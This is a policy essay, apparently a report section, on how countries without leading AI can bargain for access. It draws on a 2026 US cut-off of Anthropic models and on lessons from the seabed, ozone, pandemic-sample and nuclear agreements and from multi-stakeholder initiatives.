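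Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Customers in other countries had to wait until 1 July for Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) that day described a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to security conditions, including a promise to look for and deal with problems. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers at the government's request (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

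The order doesn't fit either form of coercion neatly, since nobody has shown that Washington wanted a concession from foreign governments. Those governments still learned about their fallback when they lost the models without notice, for a reason unrelated to their own conduct, and Anthropic and the US Commerce Department settled the terms of the models' return. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had in effect used its "kill switch" over foreign access to American AI for the first time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reported that in India the cut-off prompted proposals for a national AI fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and calls to use open and Chinese models.

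### Contracts, local hosting and open weights

Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that a US sanctions order overrides anything an American company has promised its customers. A better contract would therefore not have kept the models running. But a contract can still require the company to help a customer move to another supplier, which makes switching easier and being cut off less harmful.

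Hosting a model inside the customer's own country gives a little more protection against a cut-off. Residents of the European Union run Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, and Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if the US government forced Microsoft to stop service. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run with no outside connection. These arrangements slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but the services eventually need updates, repairs and new chips from the United States.

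Local hosting also doesn't stop the US government from obtaining data. Under the US CLOUD Act, a court can make an American company hand over data it controls abroad. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key themselves. Data is harder to protect while a model is using it, because the model normally has to process it unencrypted.

The European Commission has proposed stricter rules for governments' cloud and AI services, with four levels of protection. The highest would require full control of the supply chain, free of interference from outside the EU. Chavez thinks this could take years and cost Europe billions of euros without removing its dependence on American chips and software. That may be right, but Europe can change its ownership rules without American consent, which every other solution Chavez discusses requires.

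Open weights give the strongest protection against withdrawal. The June order could not have switched off a model that a health ministry had downloaded and was running on its own computers. The ministry would still need replacement chips, might stop receiving improvements, and would have a slightly weaker model, since open models still trail the best closed ones. A country can use an open model for services that must not stop and rent a better one for everything else. Having the open model ready also limits what a foreign supplier can charge, even if the country never needs it.

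Some governments have sought promises of continued access from the United States. It has told the United Arab Emirates that it will keep receiving American chips as long as it meets agreed security terms, a promise officials called "ironclad". An Indian official said the Americans had given India a similar assurance about AI access, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Breaking such a public promise would damage America's reputation with other buyers. But these promises aren't law, and a new president could drop them and would still have every legal power to cut off access.

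Chavez proposes that Washington limit those powers for trusted partners. Washington would list the reasons that justify a cut-off, such as passing technology to banned users or stealing a model. Except in an emergency, it would warn the partner and allow time to fix the problem. It would try smaller steps first and keep essential services such as hospitals running even after a full cut-off. Chavez would test these terms in export deals and later ask Congress to put them into law. A partner would have to accept security obligations in return, so countries with little to offer might not get the protection.

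### What other countries hold

Countries have the clearest leverage when their companies make something the AI industry can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips that train leading models, and South Korean companies dominate the market for the memory those chips use. The Netherlands could in principle refuse to join US export controls unless Washington guaranteed Dutch access to American models. But Washington can make threats too, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

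The United Arab Emirates had energy, land and money to offer. Under a partnership announced in May 2025, it gained a way to obtain large numbers of advanced American chips and agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would build at home. The Emirati company G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. That concession helped G42 get American technology but made China less useful as an alternative.

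Minerals give a country leverage only if buyers can't get them elsewhere. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, a battery metal. After it suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, the price of cobalt more than doubled. Few other countries have this kind of leverage, because many sell copper, which data centres use in large amounts, and almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, comes from China.

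More countries can use access to a large market as leverage. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could lead negotiations for the Global Majority, because it was already OpenAI's second-largest market and a major source of growth for Google. The paper suggests India could ask for both advanced models and the means to build its own. But a country that closes its market also hurts its own users, so the threat is believable only if they have a decent alternative. The European Union partly avoids this problem by setting rules for its market rather than closing it. A company that breaks the EU's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

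Governments have less control over data and talent. Companies have already copied much of the public web, and an engineer in Nairobi can accept a job offer from California. New health records or recordings of a rarely written language could be worth more, but only to a company that wants to serve the people they came from.

Votes are the one asset that poor countries hold in the same quantity as rich ones. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But the majority could not make the United States share a model or pay for anything, and major decisions are often made outside the UN. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN study of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that the G7 countries took part in all seven and 118 countries took part in none.

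### Would a bloc get more?

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle-sized countries to act together, arguing that a country that negotiates alone with a great power negotiates from weakness. Whether he is right depends on what these countries have to bargain with.

Suppose five countries each have a market that brings an AI company a profit of 10 a year, and each can bargain for half of that profit, or 5. As a bloc, they could threaten to close markets worth 50 and bargain for 25, which is still 5 each. Forming a bloc doesn't by itself get them more, because the company values Brazil's customers no less when it already has India's.

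Bargaining as a bloc helps countries when a concession has a large fixed cost. For example, if a company would have to spend 20 to build a version of its model that keeps running through a cut-off, it would rather lose one market worth 10 than build it. But it would spend the 20 to keep five such markets, which are worth 50 together.

Countries gain most from bargaining together when they would otherwise compete with each other. Suppose the company needs one new data centre, worth 100 to it, and any of the five countries could host it at a cost of 20. If they compete, they will undercut each other until the payment is barely above 20, but if they agree on terms, they can split the gain of 80 equally with the company and charge 60. The host would then have to share its gain of 40 with the other four, or they would have little reason not to undercut it. Middle-sized countries might therefore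 gain more from a pact on tax breaks for data centres than from a joint demand for cheaper models.

Leaders tried a different joint approach four days after the June order. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported that the G7 had discussed letting a limited number of trusted partners use American models. Semafor also described several countries working together to resist American and Chinese control of the technology. Everyone regained access two weeks after the G7 meeting, but Anthropic's security promises explain that at least as well as allied pressure does.

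The G7 idea also shows how a bloc can break up. Because Washington would choose who counted as trusted, each ally could do better by pleasing Washington than by standing with the others. India faced a similar choice when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign*, the group already included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and the Emirates. Countries that might have formed a bloc of suppliers had instead joined a group with the United States, their most powerful customer.

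India had reasons to sign Pax Silica. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had put it in a middle tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips, a rule the Trump administration cancelled that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as a way for Washington to promote American technology and contain China's. Membership gives India a better claim to American technology, though it may make a later threat to buy from China less convincing.

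### What the talks of 2026 produced

India joined Pax Silica during the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. At the summit, US officials offered partners complete packages of American AI, from chips to software, with help from government agencies and a new volunteer "Tech Corps". Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports* reports that an Indian official warned against depending on a single source. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* had urged India to use the summit to promote concrete ways of sharing benefits. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a final declaration that supported wider access to AI but contained only voluntary commitments.

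The UN process includes many more countries but has less power over the technology. Its scientific panel reports each year to the Global Dialogue that began in July. The General Assembly asked for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports, so the panel cannot use them to tell governments or companies what to do. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has a fund to distribute. If a small country has no experts of its own, the panel can still help it judge a company's claims.

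China supports a larger role for the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, calls for a "UN-Centered" system and for all countries to be able to develop AI on equal terms. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. US officials reject global governance of AI and prefer to deal with chosen partners. A country that wants help can use one side's offer to seek better terms from the other, but only while neither side insists on exclusivity.

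Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) concludes that the US and Chinese positions were moving further apart by July 2026. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) reports that the two governments were nevertheless setting up a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents by November.

Regional bodies have mostly produced plans. The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024, and African leaders meeting in Kigali the next year announced an AI fund with a target of $60 billion, or about $40 for each person on the continent. They still had to raise the money from public, private and charitable sources. South-East Asian governments agreed on a voluntary guide to AI ethics in 2024. The European Union is the exception, because it can pass laws that bind companies in all its member states.

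| Result | What it offers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit declaration | Shared aims on access to AI | Voluntary |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Evidence and a place to discuss it | Cannot bind states or companies |
| Africa AI fund | $60 billion for AI in Africa | Fundraising target |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains | Political declaration |
| American AI Exports Program | Packages of American technology | Government finance and diplomatic support |
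| US–UAE partnership | Advanced chips on security conditions | Government promise |
| EU AI Act | Duties on companies that sell in the EU | Law, with fines |

The meetings that included the most countries produced the weakest commitments. Countries got firmer terms when they had something specific to trade, as the Emirates did, or a market they could regulate. The American export programme is funded, but it pays for American products, so a recipient may gain useful technology but lose some of its independence.

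### The Oxford-led framework

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to combine wider access with safety. They say that current AI development could exclude billions of people, especially in the Global Majority, and that no system exists to prevent this. They define benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". They examine the obstacles to fairer governance and what a country needs before it can use what it receives. They also set out mechanisms for redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

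A country applying the framework to help nurses diagnose tuberculosis with AI would first check whether its clinics had electricity, X-ray machines and trained staff. Money from AI profits could pay for whatever was missing. A foreign developer could supply a diagnostic model and teach local engineers to adapt it to the country's patients. The developer could limit the risk of misuse by supplying a model that only reads X-rays, rather than an unrestricted general model that might also help someone design a virus.

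The danger is serious enough to justify some limits. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If someone used it to make a biological weapon, the harm could be worst in poor countries, which have fewer hospitals and laboratories to respond with. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers keep powerful models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and block it. Cloud companies could also check that customers aren't using shared chips to train a dangerous system.

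A developer that can block misuse can also cut off a whole country. But if a ministry has a general model that nobody can take away, nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that sharing on American or Chinese terms will concentrate power further, and even well-intentioned safety conditions could contribute to that. In June, one government decided what was too dangerous for the rest of the world and didn't publish its order. Other countries might accept limits more readily if they helped set them and could challenge decisions, but the leading countries would have to give up some control to allow this.

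Some kinds of sharing mostly avoid this conflict. Dennis and colleagues recommend that leading countries start now with digital infrastructure and with narrow AI tools for health, farming and public services. Neither would give a country much influence over advanced AI, but a fibre-optic cable, or a crop-disease model that runs on a farmer's phone, would keep working if the US or Chinese government later decided to stop sharing.

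## What have earlier agreements to share a resource or technology delivered?

Poorer countries bargained for a share of valuable resources and technologies long before AI. Four of their agreements with richer countries cover minerals on the deep seabed, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, samples of dangerous viruses, and nuclear technology. The ozone agreement has paid out almost $4 billion. Nobody had received a share of mining profits under the seabed agreement by the end of 2025, more than 40 years after countries first agreed how to divide them.

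### Minerals on the deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind. That seabed holds lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, which only a few companies from rich countries had much prospect of collecting. Pardo's principle became part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982.

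Poorer countries had most of the votes at the conference that wrote the convention. They also had something to trade, because the naval powers wanted guaranteed passage through straits and the negotiators treated the whole convention as a single package.

Under the 1982 terms, a company that wanted to mine would propose a site to a new International Seabed Authority. The site had to be big enough for two mines, and the company would divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one half for poorer countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant wouldn't know which half it would lose, so it would have a reason to divide the site fairly. It would pay at least $1 million a year. Once it was mining, it would owe either 5–12% of the value of its metals or a smaller charge plus 35–70% of its net proceeds. It would also have to sell its mining technology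 to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy an equivalent on the open market.

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention, partly because it forced the sale of technology, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. Companies from the three countries had much of the technology, and their governments could recognise one another's mining claims without the Authority. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would treat the convention's navigation rules as existing customary law. The United States could then claim the navigation rights it wanted without accepting the mining terms it disliked, so poorer countries had much less leverage than they had expected.

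By November 1993, 60 countries had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but almost all of them were developing countries. They faced running an Authority with few miners to regulate and few members able to pay for it. In July 1994 they accepted a revision that kept the reserved sites but dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production, the $1 million annual fee and members' duty to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Most rich countries then joined, although the US Senate never approved the convention.

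By the end of 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining, so there were no royalties to share. Mining companies had paid to train a few hundred people from developing countries, and small states such as Nauru and Tonga had sponsored exploration of reserved sites. The lack of royalties probably has more to do with the fall in metal prices in the 1980s and the difficulty of mining at a depth of four kilometres than with the weaker terms of 1994. The generous formula of 1982 might well have produced nothing either.

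The Authority can cancel a member's contract, but it has little power over a country that never joined, such as the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under an American law that covers mining in international waters. The Metals Company applied for a licence within days. The Canadian firm had been exploring sites reserved for developing countries, with Nauru and Tonga as its sponsors.

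### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Poorer countries used few CFCs, but if China and India had put a CFC refrigerator in every home, they could have cancelled out the rich countries' cuts. Both stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for the switch away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

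Rich countries contribute to the Multilateral Fund roughly in proportion to their UN dues. The Fund pays a developing country's *incremental costs*, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. If a factory needs a new production line for $900,000 but would have spent $300,000 replacing the old one anyway, its incremental cost is $600,000.

The Fund now also helps countries cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The Multilateral Fund (2025) set a standard limit of $13.76 per kilogram of HFCs eliminated for large makers of household refrigerators, so a factory that uses 50 tonnes a year could claim up to $688,000. The Fund can also pay for patents and royalties, profits lost when a chemical plant closes, and compensation for displaced workers. Poorer countries got technology because the Fund paid for it, which gave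 companies much less reason to resist than the forced sales in the seabed convention did.

Donors and recipients govern the Fund equally. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, each group has seven members on the committee that approves spending, and a decision needs a majority of each group.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that countries had pledged $5.14 billion by the end of 2025 and that the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. A year earlier, its projects had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each does, compared with a planned 488,766.

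The Fund compensates countries for the cost of cooperating, which is a narrower aim than sharing wealth. Countries that had never built a chemical industry had little to close and so could claim little, which is why the money didn't go mainly to the poorest countries. Asia and the Pacific received about 61% of the approved funding and Africa about 10%.

Countries that stayed out also faced trade restrictions. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later, they also could not export CFCs to non-members or import refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it was following the rules anyway.

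A made-up example shows how the payments and the trade restrictions worked together. Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country 20, the Fund would pay 18 of that, and exclusion from trade would cost the country 10. It would lose 2 by joining and 10 by staying out, so it would join. Without the Fund, it would lose 20 by joining and 10 by staying out, so it would prefer to stay out. Without the trade restrictions, it would lose 2 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it might stay out.

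The bargain had other advantages that are hard to reproduce. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the cuts would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Rich countries would still have gained if they had paid far more than they did. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling the substitutes.

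Countries report their own use of the chemicals, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 a team led by the American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, now also differ from reported emissions. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members responded in November 2026 by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking for more research.

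At the same meeting, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new contributions, or $120 million a year. That is almost a third less than the $175.2 million a year they had set for the previous three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fall may mean that donors are less willing to pay, but the Fund also had $335 million left over. The work on HFCs seems to be going well so far. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) found that almost all members had met their first targets and that world production had peaked in 2023.

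### Virus samples

Since the 1950s, countries have sent influenza samples to a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. Companies use the samples to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and expected that Indonesians could not afford it.

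Indonesia had leverage because an out-of-date vaccine might not work against the strain that was killing people there. But its refusal to share virus samples also endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could have missed the start of a pandemic. Countries reached a deal, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, after four years of talks.

Countries promised in the framework to share samples quickly. In return, vaccine makers that use the network sign contracts with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating at least 10% of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year, half of the network's estimated running cost when the framework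 began.

The annual payments have funded laboratories and disease monitoring in poorer countries. The promise of vaccines hasn't been tested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since the one in 2009, when rich countries bought most of the early supply. The framework didn't apply to COVID-19 because it covers only influenza.

WHO's members tried to fill that gap with the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them. At least 10% of production would be free, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. If participating manufacturers made a billion vaccine doses, WHO could expect 200 million, including at least 100 million free. Those 200 million doses would provide a single dose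 to fewer than one in seven people in Africa, even if they all went there.

These percentages don't yet bind anyone. Countries left the details to an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, and they can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex. In December 2025 more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would place enforceable duties on a company from the moment it received a pathogen (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that rigid terms so early would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to avoid the system.

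In May 2026 WHO's members gave themselves another year to negotiate and made legally binding contracts part of the negotiators' task. By July there were two proposals. African countries wanted the countries that provide samples to keep control of those samples and the raw genetic data, through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU wanted to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different ways of getting access. Both proposals would include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for tracing each sample.

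Developing countries again demanded contracts with drug companies when talks resumed in September (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That round ended without consensus, though delegates told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) that positions were converging. The annex was still unfinished in November, when countries repeated their aim of completing it by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). After that, 60 countries would still have to ratify the agreement.

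Samples are becoming a weaker source of leverage. Once a laboratory has published a virus's genetic sequence, companies can design a vaccine without a sample. Love (2026), of the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, adds in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that companies may be able to get the same pathogen from another country, and that it may be technically impractical to prove which sample or sequence they used. Love proposes that governments demand a share when they authorise a product for sale, since manufacturers can't avoid that step. But a small country that refused to authorise a vaccine during a pandemic would mainly harm its own people. The proposal would work better if large markets adopted the condition together beforehand.

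### Nuclear technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined it promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) were to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty specifies no sum of money, number of reactors or date for disarmament.

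Several countries without nuclear weapons, including Sweden and West Germany, had the skills to build them, so their restraint gave them something to bargain with. Non-nuclear countries also limited the Non-Proliferation Treaty's term to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The test-ban treaty opened for signature the next year, but it is still not in force because some countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. After the indefinite extension, non-nuclear countries could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire.

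Most countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept that promise. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is one reason, but many countries also had nuclear-armed allies to protect them, and others never wanted such weapons.

Members have received peaceful nuclear technology on a modest scale. The IAEA's main technical assistance fund receives roughly €100 million a year in voluntary contributions and has helped countries treat cancer and breed hardier crops. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power. Suppliers also restrict exports of technology that could help make a bomb, which some members see as a breach of the promised exchange.

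Countries that stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were supposed to lose access to nuclear trade. But in 2008 the main supplier countries, under American pressure, exempted India, which had never joined and had tested nuclear weapons. India could then buy reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons, while countries that had agreed not to build nuclear weapons got no extra benefit.

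Whether the five nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain depends on how people read the duty to disarm. They can point out that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000. Critics answer that most of the cuts came from separate deals between Washington and Moscow, that all five are modernising their weapons and that China is building more. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that countries must complete disarmament talks as well as begin them, but nobody can force the nuclear powers to do so.

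Members review the NPT about every five years. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, which also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The treaty stays in force when a conference fails, so it can last for decades even if members are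 deeply dissatisfied.

The IAEA also owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply is cut off for political reasons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* includes this reserve among the possible models for an international body that would give countries access to advanced AI. An AI reserve would be harder to maintain because AI systems go out of date faster than uranium, which can be stored for years.

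### Why did the ozone fund deliver more?

Four features of the ozone agreement seem to explain why it delivered more than the others. The recipients controlled something the donors needed, the agreement specified what the donors would pay for, countries that stayed out faced costs, and the benefits arrived early.

| | Ozone | Influenza | Nuclear | Seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipients controlled something others needed** | Yes, their future use of CFCs | Yes, but less once sequences could replace samples | Yes, especially before 1995 | Mostly votes |
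| **Payments were specified** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes in 1982, much less after 1994 |
| **Outsiders faced costs** | Yes, trade restrictions | Partly, since companies need a contract to get samples | Partly, with an exemption for India | Very few |
| **Benefits came early** | Yes, within a few years | Money did, but vaccines await a pandemic | Some technology did | No |

Control over something the donors need looks important in all four cases. Indonesia got companies to negotiate by withholding samples, while the majority of countries in the seabed talks had little that a mining company couldn't do without. That control can also weaken, as it did when non-nuclear countries gave up the threat to let their treaty expire and when sequencing made virus samples easier to replace.

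The seabed bargain failed even though its 1982 terms were at least as precise as the ozone fund's. The countries that were supposed to provide the money and technology had not accepted those terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has lasted more than half a century with almost no numbers in it. Its members also gain security when their neighbours don't build nuclear weapons, so they may have reason to stay even if the promised technology and disarmament disappoint them.

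What a country loses by staying out of an agreement matters most when that country is powerful. The United States joined the ozone agreement and helped impose trade restrictions on non-members. When it stayed out of the seabed agreement, the members weakened their terms rather than try to punish it.

Early payments gave people in recipient countries a reason to defend the ozone agreement. By the end of 1993, the Fund was supporting government ozone offices and factories in many developing countries. But it is hard to separate the effect of early payments from that of a cheap and effective technology, since a seabed fund could not have made early payments when there was no mining.

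Four chosen cases can't establish what makes such a bargain succeed. Even if each of the four features is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four. It is also easy to find features that fit once the results are known, and cost would fit just as well as these four. Countries pledged an average of less than $150 million a year to the ozone fund, a small sum for rich governments. The same governments might refuse to share AI profits on a scale that changed people's lives.

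### Where AI differs

Private companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government that promises to share them has to pay the companies or compel them. The seabed convention relied on compulsion, which helped dissuade the United States from joining. The ozone fund used payment, and the influenza framework used contracts with companies. An AI fund could buy licences or computing time for poorer countries, although the cost would depend on what the companies charged.

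AI also changes much faster than states can negotiate agreements like these. Negotiators spent nine years writing the seabed convention, and it took effect twelve years after that. A particular AI model would be obsolete long before an agreement that slow gave anyone access to it. An agreement could instead promise access to whichever model is newest, or a share of computing capacity, and set new budgets every few years, as the ozone fund does.

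AI is cheaper to share than factory technology because it can be copied. Each refrigerator factory needs its own equipment, while a thousand clinics can use copies of one model. But copying also makes AI harder to control. Inspectors can count nuclear fuel, and scientists can detect CFCs in the air, but a copied model leaves no comparable trace.

Outsiders would also be harder to penalize. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that countries could refuse to import AI from places that an international body had not certified, much as they can keep out aircraft from countries that don't meet safety standards. A ban on a company's paid service might work, but officials would struggle to stop people from downloading an open model. If the uncertified country were the United States or China, many governments would hesitate to give up its AI.

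Finally, nobody knows how much advanced AI will be worth or who will earn it. The seabed negotiators argued for years about how to divide wealth that had still not appeared four decades later. The ozone negotiators avoided this problem by paying costs they could estimate, such as that of a new production line. An AI agreement could likewise pay a country's costs of following a safety rule. The country would receive these payments even if AI profits were disappointing, but it would receive no more than its costs if profits were enormous, unless the agreement also gave it a percentage of them.

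## How can a negotiation give weaker parties real influence?

Donors to the ozone fund can't approve spending without a majority of the recipients. Workers and local communities rarely have that much power in *multi-stakeholder initiatives*, standing bodies in which companies, civil society groups and sometimes governments set rules together. Campaigners and companies created many of these bodies in the 1990s and 2000s, when governments were doing little about sweatshops, deforestation and other abuses in foreign supply chains. Many people now favour the same model for AI, so it matters whether the earlier bodies helped the people with the least power.

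### What did 40 earlier initiatives achieve?

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) draws on ten years of research into 40 international initiatives that set standards for industries from coffee and toys to mining and private security. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures. The report concluded that the initiatives had failed to protect human rights, though they had often helped companies and campaigners learn from and trust each other.

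Only 13% of the initiatives gave any seats on their governing bodies to the people they affected, such as farm workers or the neighbours of a mine. Campaign groups held seats instead, but they were often short of money and usually needed companies' support to pass a reform. The standards reflected this weak representation. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, more than half encouraged or mentioned a fair or living wage, but only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

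Monitoring was weak too. Most initiatives didn't require any unannounced inspections. MSI Integrity examined the procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives and found that none dealt with all the reasons a worker might keep quiet, such as fear of reprisals or an auditor who doesn't speak her language. Thirteen of the 40 initiatives had no complaints procedure of their own, and only three of the other 27 required anyone to consult the injured people about the remedy.

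Companies didn't need most of the seats to get their way. *The New Regulators* (2017), an earlier survey of 45 initiatives by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, could compare seats on 43 governing bodies. Civil society had the most seats on 18 and companies on 16. But a company that dislikes a reform can delay it until the campaigners run out of money, or leave the initiative.

These studies don't prove that the initiatives made no difference. Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on workers and communities in the previous five years, so there is little good evidence of success or failure. Initiatives may also form in industries where abuses are unusually common. CIFOR's *Multi-stakeholder initiatives in land use decision-making* describes a literature split between people who consider such initiatives the most democratic option and people who think they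 waste resources and protect business as usual. More recent evidence from the food industry supports the critics on how the initiatives are run. *A qualitative analysis of multistakeholder initiatives in the global food system* (van der Akker, 2024), based on interviews with 31 participants, reports that the initiatives struggled to be inclusive, had large inequalities of power and lacked clear lines of accountability.

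### How companies influenced the EU's AI code

The European Union tried to include a wide range of people when it drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that develop these models but leaves out much of the detail. A company can meet its duties by following the code, or show that it complies in another way. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024, and more than 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part.

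Model developers had much better access than anyone else, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl. The Commission's AI Office invited them to special workshops with the experts. Fifteen of the companies on the reported guest list, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. About 350 other organisations, among them small businesses, universities and rights groups, could attend only the larger meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer, but couldn't unmute themselves.

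Access therefore depended on what a company made as well as on its size. Mistral, a French developer far smaller than Google, was invited. But size mattered once the drafts arrived, because everyone had the same short deadlines. A large company could give a draft to a team of lawyers and engineers, while many campaign groups had one or two people following the whole process.

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination be made an optional risk. The third draft made that change and also softened the copyright rules. The final code, published in July 2025, restored some of what the third draft had removed.

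| | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large-scale illegal discrimination** | Companies must assess it | Optional in most cases | Not a named risk, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| **Copyright in other people's datasets** | Companies must check | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | No separate measure |
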